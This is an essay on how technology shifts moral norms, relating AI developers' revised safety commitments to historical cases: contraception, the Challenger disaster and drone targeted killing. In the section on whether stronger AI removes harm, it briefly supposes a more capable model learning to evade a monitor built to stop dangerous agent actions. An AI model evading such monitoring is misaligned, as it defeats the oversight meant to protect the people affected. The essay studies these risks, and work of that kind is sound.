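# How acquiring powerful AI may change what developers and states value

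## What it means for a developer or a state to change its values

In September 2023, when AI language models were little more than chat programs, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, when language models could browse the web, write and run code, and operate computers, it published a revised policy without that pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

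New technologies have often changed what people consider good, permitted or required. Philosophers call this techno-moral change, whether or not the change is for the better. The actors that matter most for AI are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of the time, and the states that regulate, buy and compete over those models. Many of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit how they build or use AI in order to prevent serious harm. If holding a powerful technology changes what its holder wants, promises made beforehand are a poor guide to what the holder will do afterwards. If promises are broken for some other reason, a different remedy is needed.

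### Values, norms and commitments

A final value is something an actor wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. A developer might want a lead over its rivals because the lead funds safety research, or it might want the lead for its own sake. Observers can't tell which from the developer's conduct until keeping the lead conflicts with funding safety research.

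A norm is a shared expectation about how certain actors should behave, which others enforce with disapproval or sanctions. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, compare many moral rules to strategies in a game of cooperation, where a rule works by increasing the psychological and social penalties for defecting. So an actor can follow a norm without caring about what it protects, and can abandon it once the penalties become small.

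*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the safety policies of AI developers from version to version. It counts as a commitment any statement by which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A revision counts as material in the paper if it changes the commitment's scope, its trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence. Many safety commitments take an if-then form, in which the developer applies a stated safeguard or stops if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Such a commitment can fail without being repealed, because the developer also decides whether a model has reached that level and may be tempted to judge that it has not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic itself cited this temptation as a reason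 for revising its policy.

### In what sense an organisation can value anything

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes was plainly metaphor. In his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law only means that most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, grants that this may be true of loose collections of people but denies that it is true of organised ones. List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states that set goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those representations. Firms, courts and states meet these conditions. Even a thermostat arguably meets them, and a firm can do so without feeling anything.

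A group's priorities can also differ from those of any one member. List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List is concerned with blame, but the case also suggests that a low regard for safety can exist in routines that no single manager chose.

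An organisation's stated aims are the easiest evidence of its values to find, but also the weakest. Its decision rules are stronger evidence, especially those that set who can stop a release and whom that person answers to. A record of the trade-offs it has made is stronger still. A developer that holds back a profitable model for three months to finish a safety test shows that it values the test more than the profit it gives up. A state makes a similar trade-off when it obeys a treaty that weakens its army.

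### Four explanations of a dropped commitment

A toy calculation helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose a developer delays a release whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the delay prevents a serious accident, *L* is how bad the developer considers the accident to be, and *C* is what the delay costs, in the same units. With *p* at 1 per cent, *L* at 500 and *C* at 4, the expected harm is 5, which exceeds 4, and the developer delays. A year later it has stopped delaying. Any of these would account for it:

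- The developer values different things. It now puts *L* at 300, so the expected harm comes to 3.
- It believes different things. It still puts *L* at 500 but now thinks *p* is 0.6 per cent, which also gives 3.
- Its incentives or constraints changed. A rival is about to launch, and *C* has risen to 6.
- Different people are in charge. The new chief executive always put *L* at 300. This is a selection effect: the values common in a group shift because of who survives, joins or leaves, and nobody has changed their mind.

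The explanations can also combine. Competition raises *C*, and it can also lower *p*, because a delay prevents less harm if a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. A real fall in *L* might be moral learning, where new evidence, experience or argument justifies the change. It might also be value drift, where the change has no such justification and the actor would have rejected it beforehand.

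In all four cases, an outsider would see that the delays have stopped. Telling the cases apart requires evidence about timing, comparable actors, and what happens when the pressure ends.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | The actor skimps on safety even where safety is cheap, and carries on after the pressure eases | It restores the safeguard once rivals or laws allow |
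| Different beliefs | Test results or incidents precede the change, and internal forecasts move with them | The available evidence stayed the same or pointed the other way |
| Different incentives or constraints | The change follows a rival's launch, a new law or a shortage of money | Others under the same pressure keep their commitments |
| Different people | The change follows resignations, a takeover or an election | The same people reverse themselves |

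Incentives need particular scrutiny because they alone can change conduct a great deal. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

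The preregistered main predictions failed. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum chose Unsafe about as often as players facing a 60 per cent maximum, and a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just played Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to matter, although that effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. These patterns come from exploring the data afterwards, so they need replication. Appetite for risk also differs from concern about harming others, and in this game the setback affected only the player who took the risk. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a rival's last move can change what people do without changing their underlying attitudes.

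### Why public statements cannot settle it

An actor whose values have changed has an incentive to attribute the change to beliefs or circumstances, because that sounds better, and an honest actor whose circumstances changed will give the same explanation. The reasons Anthropic offered for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy (ambiguous capability thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone) all concern beliefs or constraints. However, thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers saw a broken commitment. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have broken a commitment and been sincere about its reasons.

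Official accounts of changes are also incomplete. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive safety policies from seven developers. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some explanation of its changes, but these explanations failed to identify 64 per cent of 392 material changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general class of commitment counts as identifying a change. Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, though developers also added 173 new commitments. Developers were more likely to leave a weakening unidentified (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent). Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI that accelerates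 research.

Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no human other than Zhu coded independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the gap between the strict and lenient figures is less reliable than the direction of the result. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a summary of changes may simply be most enthusiastic about the parts they added.

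A developer's public document and its practice can change independently, so even a complete list of changes to the document may not show how the practice has changed. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, a developer might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the opposite.

Some shifts in values are never announced, because nobody decides on them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how each generation of models that developers release without catastrophe widens the accepted baseline for the next, until stricter standards become hard to argue for. The people involved would probably call this learning from experience, and some of it is, but the experience is limited. Ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 26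 per cent per release, and applying that bound to the eleventh model assumes that it is no more dangerous than the first ten.

### Six ways a technology can change morals

Danaher and Sætra define their subject as change in how people perceive the Good (what is worth pursuing) and the Right (what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden), and in how they act on those perceptions. They take no position on whether moral truth itself can change. Without claiming that the list is complete, they describe six mechanisms:

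- New options. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which raised a new question about organ donation. Most ethicists came to accept the practice.
- Changed costs. Anonymous comments made it cheap to insult people online, and politeness there suffered.
- New relationships. Transport and telecommunications put people in touch with distant strangers, and they then have to work out what they owe them.
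- Changed expectations within relationships. Once everyone carries a phone, a worker who does not answer has some explaining to do. A few countries have responded by restricting out-of-hours email from employers.
- Shifted power. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest when customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone.
- Changed perception. Ultrasound shows expecting parents a separate being and a possible patient. A newer example is still only a warning: Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, fears that being visible to the system will come to mean being eligible for rescue.

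*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that these effects depend on the concepts people use. For example, the ventilator's moral consequences were partly due to people adopting the concept of "brain death". In AI policy, the concept of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose, may play a similar role. A developer that judges a model by its marginal risk can accept a release that it would have refused based on absolute risk.

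Most of the six change something other than values, at least at first. New options and lower costs change incentives, new ways of seeing change beliefs, and a shift in power can put different people in charge. Final values may change later, when people come to approve of what they first did for convenience. Longo describes an early stage of this in organisations, where habits formed at a control screen become the accepted view of how the work should be done. Longo's argument rests on a literature review, and nobody has yet measured how often final values go on to change.

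### Technology as one cause among several

Technology can strengthen norms as well as loosen them. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) found both effects when they studied what they call technomoral revolutions, which are radical changes in a society's moral practices in which technology plays a noteworthy part.

Hopster and colleagues use the duel as their example of unsettling. In their account, fighting with swords took years of training, which mostly aristocrats had. Pistols took much less, so middle-class men could duel too, and a ritual that had marked out gentlemen lost its purpose. By the mid-nineteenth century, duelling had died out in Britain. But the historian Robert Shoemaker, whose account of the weapons they rely on, rejects the idea that the middle classes spoiled the duel, because the great majority of duellists in the London records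 remained gentlemen, although the share of others rose.

The plough, by contrast, held a moral order in place. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so in societies that adopted the plough, men worked the fields and women worked at home. Research by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, which Hopster and colleagues draw on, found that these societies still have less equal gender norms. Fewer women do paid work, own businesses or sit in parliament, even after controlling for income, religion and many other factors. The effect is small but robust. Customs such as dowry grew up around the division of labour and helped to preserve it long after most people had stopped farming.

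Hopster and colleagues argue that technology may enable a change in values, trigger it or push it past a tipping point, but that it always acts alongside law, religion, economics and deliberate campaigning. They reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology settles its culture, its norms and its members' conduct, which an account of this kind might be accused of assuming. Danaher and Sætra likewise decline to presume that technology is decisive. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) gives law a role of its own, citing the European Union's data protection regulation, which redirected how privacy developed as a value when digital markets put it under pressure. If determinism were true, safety commitments would be nearly pointless, because norms would give way once the capability arrived, whatever anyone had promised.

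Duelling is evidence against determinism. Rifled barrels and sights could have made duelling pistols much deadlier, but duellists in Britain developed norms that discouraged both. They also stood further apart as pistols became more accurate, so fewer of them died than when duellists fought with swords.

The moderate position is easier to defend than determinism, but it predicts less. Danaher and Sætra concede that the moral effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, and their own material supports this. Washing machines can be read as having freed women to take jobs outside the home, or as having raised the standard of cleanliness and left women doing more laundry than before.

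## How contraception weakened the norm against premarital sex

Philosophers often use the contraceptive pill as an example of techno-moral change. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) uses it as one of three historical cases, alongside the early pregnancy test and brain death. There is also quantitative research on contraception in general. Surveys recorded whether Americans had premarital sex and whether they approved of it, and economists have modelled how a change in behaviour could lead to a change in attitudes.

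In the proposed mechanism, the norm against premarital sex serves to prevent births outside marriage. Contraception makes premarital sex less likely to lead to such births, so people break the norm more often. Parents, churches and courts then have less reason to put effort into teaching it. Disapproval fades last, because many people grew up when the norm had a clear purpose.

Having a child outside marriage once caused severe hardship. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that even the best-paid working women in 1860s France had less than a franc a day left for food after paying for rent, clothes, laundry, heat and light. A wet nurse would have cost them about as much as all those bills combined. Churches and parishes had to support the children whom unmarried mothers abandoned, so they had a financial as well as a moral interest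 in the norm. Between 1710 and 1750, premarital sex accounted for 69 per cent of criminal cases in New Haven, Connecticut.

### How much shame parents choose to teach

In the model that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built, a young woman compares the benefit of sex before marriage with its expected cost. In simplified notation, she goes ahead if

*b* > *q* × (*H* + *S* − *P*)

Here *b* is the benefit and *q* is the chance that she becomes pregnant as a teenager. *H* is how much a birth outside marriage would reduce her earnings and marriage prospects, *S* is the shame she would feel about it, and *P* is the relief of knowing that her peers are doing the same.

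Her parents choose *S*. They care about her later standard of living, but teaching shame takes time and effort, so they stop when the gain from teaching a little more no longer justifies the time and effort. Better contraception reduces this gain in two ways. The prospect of shame deters less when pregnancy is unlikely, and each young woman it does deter was less likely to become pregnant anyway. If nothing else changes, the gain from an extra unit of shame is therefore proportional to *q*².

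In the model, *q* is 45 per cent in 1900. The other numbers in this example are invented: *H* is 120, *S* is 80, *P* is zero, and *b* is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across young women. The expected loss is 0.45 × 200 = 90, so only the 10 per cent of women whose *b* is above 90 have premarital sex. By 2000, better contraception has lowered *q* to 20 per cent in the model. The expected loss falls to 40, and 60 per cent have premarital sex, although nobody's values have changed yet.

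Now suppose that teaching the last 20 points of shame takes parents effort worth 2, and that avoiding a birth outside marriage is worth 100 to them. At the old risk, those 20 points deter 9 per cent of young women, which gives parents an average benefit of 0.09 × 0.45 × 100 = 4.05, more than the effort. At the new risk, they deter 4 per cent, and the benefit falls to 0.04 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.8, less than the effort. Parents therefore stop teaching them, *S* falls to 60, and the share of young women who have premarital sex rises to 64 per cent.

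The parents in this example still have the same final values. They want their daughters to do well, and shame was always a means to that. But a daughter who feels shame experiences it as part of what she cares about, so when parents teach less of it, the next generation has different values. In this way, changed incentives can change values without anyone deciding that the old ones were mistaken.

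Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted the full model to American data from around 2000 and then ran it from 1900 onwards. In the model, the share of young women having sex before marriage rose from 26 to 64 per cent. The actual share, measured at age 19, rose more steeply, from 6 per cent in 1900 to about 75 per cent a century later. Adding a church or state that pressures parents lowered the model's 1900 figure to 17 per cent, still above the actual 6 per cent.

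They also modelled what would have happened if parents had kept teaching as much shame as in 1900. By the end of the period, 53 per cent of young women would have had sex before marriage, compared with 64 per cent when parents adjusted. So about 70 per cent of the rise in the model comes from the lower risk of pregnancy and would have happened even without a change in upbringing. Judging by behaviour alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much values changed.

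In the model, parents' effort to instill shame hardly changes until the 1980s and then drops sharply. Until then, the lower risk of pregnancy made shame less useful for each young woman, but it also brought more young women close to choosing premarital sex, so a little shame could still change their decision. These effects roughly cancelled out for eighty years. A technology can therefore improve steadily for a long time while parents keep teaching a norm almost as much as before, until that teaching collapses.

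### Practice changed before attitudes

In 1968, only 15 per cent of American women thought sex before marriage was not wrong or only sometimes wrong, but about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had done so. By 1983, 45 per cent of women held that view, and 73 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex. In an early draft of the model, Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2008) present it as a formal version of the sociologist William Ogburn's idea that culture lags behind technology.

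The figures compare the behaviour of 19-year-olds with the opinions of women of all ages, so attitudes would lag somewhat even if each generation's views matched its own behaviour perfectly. In the 2014 version of the model, attitudes lag only because the women surveyed still include older ones raised under a stricter regime. The figures therefore do not establish that people first broke the norm and then persuaded themselves to abandon it. Something else could have changed young people's behaviour and opinions at the same time.

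Later surveys fit the generational account. According to *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012* (2015), the share of adults who considered premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 58 per cent in 2010–2012, mainly because more permissive generations replaced stricter ones. The survey organisation NORC found that in 2012, adults under 35 were still 20.8 percentage points more permissive on the question than those aged 65 and over.

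Contraception also makes an affair less likely to produce a child, yet Downey found in *Sexual morality* that disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in more than fifty years, and NORC found almost no difference between young and old. This is probably because pregnancy was never the main objection to adultery. An affair betrays a spouse whether or not a child results, so contraception left most of the harm in place. Nickel and colleagues write that privacy and autonomy replaced "chastity and fidelity" in public discourse about sex, but the surveys suggest that only the norm of chastity weakened.

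The model explains class differences less well. It predicts that daughters of better-off families will learn more shame and give up the norm later, because their families have more to lose from a birth outside marriage. But *Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016), a study of 86 birth cohorts, supports the opposite order for premarital sex, with higher-status people becoming tolerant before others. The spread of ideas through universities or the media would explain that pattern more naturally than parents' calculations about risk.

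### Did contraception cause the change?

The pill cannot have started the rise in premarital sex. American regulators approved it in 1960, but few young single women could get it before the late 1960s. Wu, Martin and England (2017), in *The Decoupling of Sex and Marriage*, found that about half of the women born in the late 1930s and early 1940s had already had sex before marrying. In an older survey they review, by Klassen and colleagues, the figure was 8 per cent for women born before 1900, about 30 per cent for those born in the 1910s and 1920s, and 39 per cent for those born in the 1930s. Some of the rise may reflect greater honesty, since women who came of age under a strict norm had more reason to hide breaking it.

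In a 2004 University of Florida study, the historian Alan Petigny uses premarital pregnancies to date the start of the sexual revolution to the 1940s. He argues that Americans wanted to live in the moment after fifteen years of depression and war. Later marriage can't explain the early rise in premarital sex, because the average age at first marriage fell between 1900 and 1960, according to the American broadcaster PBS.

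These dates are less of a problem for Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, whose account also covers condoms, other methods and better information. They think the pill had very little effect on teenagers because so few used it. But their evidence on the early decades is thin. They put the chance of pregnancy in a year of sexual activity at 72 per cent in 1900 and 59 per cent in the early 1960s, and assume it fell in a straight line in between. This decline is modest compared with the fivefold rise in premarital sex between women born before 1900 and those born in the 1930s.

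A better test of the pill's effects uses differences between American states. States gave unmarried women under 21 the right to consent to their own medical care at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, largely for reasons unrelated to contraception. Researchers can therefore compare women of the same age who could and could not get the pill without a parent's permission. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) used this method to conclude that the pill led college-educated women to marry later and enter professions such as law and medicine. *More Power to the Pill* (Bailey 2006) found that access before age 21 reduced the chance of having a first child before 22 by 14 to 18 per cent and increased women's participation in the labour force in their late twenties by about 8 per cent.

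Both studies depend on knowing when each state's law changed. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, checked the statutes and court rulings and found dates that differed from Goldin and Katz's for 27 states and from Bailey's for 20. Goldin and Katz had found that college-educated women with early access were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be married before 23. When Myers reran their analysis on their data with the corrected dates, the effect disappeared.

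Young women had gained access to abortion at around the same time, and this did have large effects. Myers estimates that where abortion was legal and minors could consent to it, the share of women giving birth before 19 was 5.0 percentage points lower than the 16.2 per cent predicted without access to either abortion or the pill. The share marrying before 19 was 5.5 points lower, largely because fewer couples married in response to a pregnancy. The pill's estimated effect was larger in one version of the analysis, which left out states whose residents could easily travel elsewhere for a legal abortion. In that version, the pill reduced the share giving birth before 19 by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 for abortion.

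The published article, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), again credits abortion for the delay in marriage and motherhood but concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution. Women with more access to the pill as teenagers began having sex younger. In the 2012 draft, Myers suggests that the extra sexual activity offset each woman's lower risk of pregnancy, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. This part of the argument relies on trends across generations, which are weaker evidence than the comparison between states.

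It is also hard to reconcile with the view that few teenagers used the pill. In 1996, the economist George Akerlof and colleagues suggested a possible explanation, which Myers takes up. Once the pill existed, women may have come under pressure to have sex whether or not they took it. If that is right, a technology can weaken a norm even among people it does not protect.

None of these comparisons between states measures moral approval, so they cannot test whether contraception reduced shame. The most direct evidence on shame comes from a survey of American adolescents in the mid-1990s. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that those who felt one standard deviation less shame were about 5 percentage points more likely to start having sex before the next round of the survey. So shame still restrained behaviour, but this finding doesn't explain why shame had declined.

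The law also changed for reasons that did not depend on contraception. In *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that disadvantaged children born outside marriage because it denied them equal protection. Contraception probably helped to weaken the norm, alongside wartime disruption and new ideas about equality, but nobody has measured its share of the effect.

### Stronger AI does not remove the harm

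The mechanism depends on the harm becoming rarer. If the risk of pregnancy had grown, parents would have taught more shame. Safety rules for AI guard against accidents and misuse, which a more capable model can make more severe and perhaps more likely. If developers and states responded as those parents would have, acquiring more powerful AI would make them stricter.

The analogy predicts that a norm will erode only where safeguards reduce the risk it guards against, or where people think they do. If a developer requires a human to approve every action its AI agents take, and then builds a monitor that reliably stops dangerous actions, the rule loses most of its purpose. Dropping it could then be moral learning or just a sensible response to new facts.

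Even then, making an act safer can increase total harm if people do it much more often. In the shame model, the share of young women with a birth outside marriage rose from 11.7 to 13.1 per cent while contraception improved. Likewise, if a safeguard halves the risk of each AI deployment and developers respond by deploying three times as often, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

The other reason is that values outlast the conditions that produced them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues imagine a girl who grows up in a country with poor contraception and moves at about 15 to a country with good contraception. She remains more cautious than her new neighbours because her parents prepared her for a different risk. The reverse could happen at an AI company, where staff who learned their habits while the monitor worked might keep them after a stronger model had learned to evade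 it. Staff turn over much faster than generations, so the old caution could also disappear within a few years.

Developers also start with weaker reasons of their own to maintain a safety norm than parents, churches and parishes had. The parents in the model cared about the person at risk, and churches and parishes bore part of the cost when the norm failed. A developer bears only some of the damage that its AI does to strangers.

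### When the risk only seems to have fallen

Pregnancy is common and visible enough for people to judge the risk fairly well, but catastrophic accidents are so rare that an organisation can use dangerous methods for years without one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described what may happen during those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

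Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design did not allow for the gas to erode them. Engineers first found erosion after a flight in 1981. They investigated, decided the rings had a large enough margin of safety, and kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable, partly because the earlier flights had returned safely.

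Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which members of a group come to see as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from the standard. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not believe they were gambling with lives. Nobody at NASA had to argue that safety mattered less, and Nickel and colleagues make the related point that moral routines can change without open dispute.

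The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, had already identified the flaw in this reasoning. The rings were not meant to erode at all, so erosion meant that the design was failing, and surviving it was no evidence of safety. Challenger took off on a colder morning than any earlier flight. According to the commission's figures, the rings had suffered heat damage on all four of the coldest earlier flights but on only three of the twenty warmer ones, a pattern the engineers could have noticed.

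Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, replied in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had blamed culture for what was really the result of power. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. In Perrow's view, some people had kept their standards and lost the argument. Vaughan answers that the same engineers had accepted erosion on earlier flights, and that by the standards everyone had come to share, their evidence about the cold looked too weak to stop a launch.

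Both may be partly right, but their explanations call for different remedies. Giving engineers the power to stop a launch would have saved the crew if Perrow is right, but if Vaughan is right, those engineers might still have approved the earlier flights that made this one seem acceptable. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 didn't settle the question. Investigators found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, much as Vaughan would have predicted, but they also blamed schedule pressure.

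A more general objection is that organisations relax their tolerances all the time, often for good reasons, and that Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Nobody has counted the relaxations that did no harm, so we cannot tell from the study how often the pattern leads to an accident. But the study does provide a way to recognise the pattern before one happens, by asking whether the people who relaxed a standard had new evidence about the hazard or only more completed flights. Vaughan could answer this for each NASA flight because the design had ruled out erosion and the engineers had recorded each reason for accepting it. If an AI developer's capability thresholds are vague, an outsider would struggle even to say when the developer first departed from them.

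## How precision weapons changed the norm against assassination

NASA's engineers relaxed their standard gradually and mostly thought they were following the rules. But the US officials who began killing named terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 knew they were departing from a rule, and at first they kept the decision secret. Armed drones then helped make such killings routine. Their precision weapons can hit a single car or room, and that accuracy also made people less willing to accept bystander deaths.

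*Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) defines targeted killing as the deliberate killing of a specific person whom officials selected in advance, without any independent judicial process. Whether this counts as assassination is disputed, and American officials answered differently before and after 2001.

### The ban before armed drones

European states had condemned assassination since the seventeenth century, partly out of self-interest. Thomas (2000), in *Norms and Security*, argues that the norm benefited great powers because it left large-scale war, where they had the advantage, as the acceptable kind of violence. The norm protected even hated enemies. *State Practice in Assassination* (2024), an article on the military-law blog Articles of War, reports that when a British military attaché offered to shoot Hitler in 1939, the foreign secretary replied that Britain had not yet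 reached the stage of using assassination in place of diplomacy.

In 1975, a US Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee reported that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, and it recommended a law against assassination. President Gerald Ford instead issued an executive order in February 1976 that banned "political assassination" without defining it. A later president could change the order without asking Congress or even telling the public. Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978, and Ronald Reagan repeated the ban in Executive Order 12333 in 1981.

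The ban did not define assassination, and officials soon disagreed about what it prohibited. In 1984, a White House aide proposed hiring Lebanese teams to kill the people behind bombings of American facilities. The CIA's top lawyer thought self-defence could justify the killings, but the agency's leaders thought they would break the ban. Reagan approved the plan, then abandoned it after one prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed eighty people. Trenta, who has studied the history of American assassination policy, writes that by 1986 the administration had the legal and political means to kill terrorists and the leaders who supported them.

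Even so, the ban restrained officials. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in 1998, Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officials later testified that they understood this as an order to try to take him alive, and one senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill him. In July 2001, when Israel was the only country with a programme of targeted killings, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition" over the programme. The US ambassador to Israel called the killings extrajudicial.

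### From one strike to hundreds

In 1999, a CIA surveillance drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike, and he got away. The government then hurried to put missiles on the drone. A week before the September 2001 attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, reportedly said it would be "a terrible mistake" for the agency to operate such a weapon. Four days after the attacks, he presented a plan to hunt down al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world and briefed the president's advisers on armed drones. The first armed mission flew over Afghanistan on 7 October.

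The first targeted strike outside a conventional battlefield killed an al-Qaeda operative and five other people in Yemen in November 2002. The second came in 2004, in Pakistan. By one count that Banka and Quinn cite, the Bush administration carried out nine such strikes before its final year and 36 during it. Barack Obama authorised 563 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen over two terms, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Some of these were "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious, so the number of targeted killings in the strict sense is lower.

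Obama had criticised his predecessor for detaining suspects without trial and for interrogation methods that many considered torture. Killing a suspect made both unnecessary, and Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA until February 2009, believed this was partly why the new administration liked the programme. If Hayden was right, a stricter norm on how to treat prisoners helped weaken the norm against killing.

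### How officials renamed the practice

The Bush administration kept the ban, but its lawyers argued that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and was defending itself, so killing the group's members was not assassination. One official later told a reporter anonymously that the self-defence exemption was "a legal fabrication to save face". Under Obama, the Justice Department widened the meaning of an "imminent" threat, so that an al-Qaeda leader could pose one even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Officials still called assassination unlawful and repugnant, and the attorney general objected to using the word for drone strikes.

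*Norm transformation and the institutionalization of targeted killing in the US* (Pratt, 2018) describes three processes that reinforced each other. Officials redefined targeted killing as distinct from assassination, drones eased concerns about precision, and two administrations overruled senior dissenters inside the CIA. Pratt argues that the prohibition survived but its content changed. People could remain sincerely opposed to assassination while approving killings that their predecessors would have called assassinations.

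Secrecy gave the new category time to become normal. Banka and Quinn call the method quasi-secrecy, and in their model it has four stages:

1. The government secretly permits what it used to forbid.
2. Reporters describe the new practice, and officials refuse to confirm or deny it.
3. Officials leak flattering details while the programme stays classified.
4. If opposition is weak, the government admits to the practice and releases selected facts.

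Official secrecy about CIA drone strikes left critics without agreed facts or an official who would argue with them on the record. When asked in 2011 whether the CIA had a drone programme, Obama's counterterrorism adviser joked that if it did, the agency would surely run it with the utmost care. The administration did not publish casualty figures until 2016, and few people reacted. Banka and Quinn suggest that after years of news reports, many people assumed the proper authorities had settled the legal and moral questions long ago.

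They do not claim that either administration planned it this way, and some of the secrecy had other causes. Yemen and Pakistan, for example, had allowed strikes on condition that Washington did not claim responsibility for them. Quasi-secrecy is also not enough to make a practice acceptable. The CIA's use of torture combined secrecy with leaks and new legal definitions too, but never won the same acceptance. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 83 per cent of respondents supported Obama's targeted killing policy. Polls taken after the fact can't show how far opinion had moved, but they show that the practice had become politically safe.

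Personnel changes cannot explain the first step, because the same people reversed themselves. Tenet did so within two weeks, and Powell, who had criticised Israel in July, was talking about revisiting the limits on covert operations by September. Their final values probably did not change that fast. The attacks changed what they believed about the threat and what the public would forgive. Some of the people who carried out the policy never accepted it. Elliot Ackerman, a CIA officer during the Obama years, recalled that most of his colleagues felt they were violating Executive Order 12333.

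Hiring later contributed to the change in the norm. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center grew from 300 employees to 2,000, and by one estimate more than half of the people who joined the agency after 2001 worked only on hunting individuals. These recruits had never worked under the old interpretation of the assassination ban.

### How much did drones matter?

The timing suggests drones did not start the change. In early 2001, Georgia congressman Bob Barr introduced a bill to lift the assassination ban, and it attracted no cosponsors (Thomas 2001, *Another tool against terror*). After the September 11 attacks, a similar proposal from Barr gained fourteen. Armed drones were available at both times, so the attacks must account for most of the difference. Banka and Quinn think targeted killing would probably have been part of the war on terror even without drones, because special forces and contractors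 had already received orders to prepare for it.

Drones matter more for explaining the programme's scale. Reagan had given up on killing terrorists partly because his advisers doubted that it would work. Drones made success more likely and, because they carried no pilot, left no dead or captured Americans for a president to explain. Presidents therefore had less reason to read the ban strictly. It's hard to imagine special forces carrying out more than 500 raids in three countries without a failure that would have turned the public against the programme.

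The ban on assassination rested on two broader commitments, to the sovereignty of states and to the protection of individual lives, and these can conflict. A government that kills a terrorist abroad infringes another state's sovereignty, but it can claim to be protecting people he would have killed. It may therefore be too simple to say that the norm eroded. On this view, officials exploited a conflict that already existed, and accounts that concentrate on the shock of 2001 miss the slow reinterpretation that began in the 1980s. The view explains well why officials appealed to American lives and to precision. But it can explain almost any outcome, because whatever a government does will usually fit one of the two commitments.

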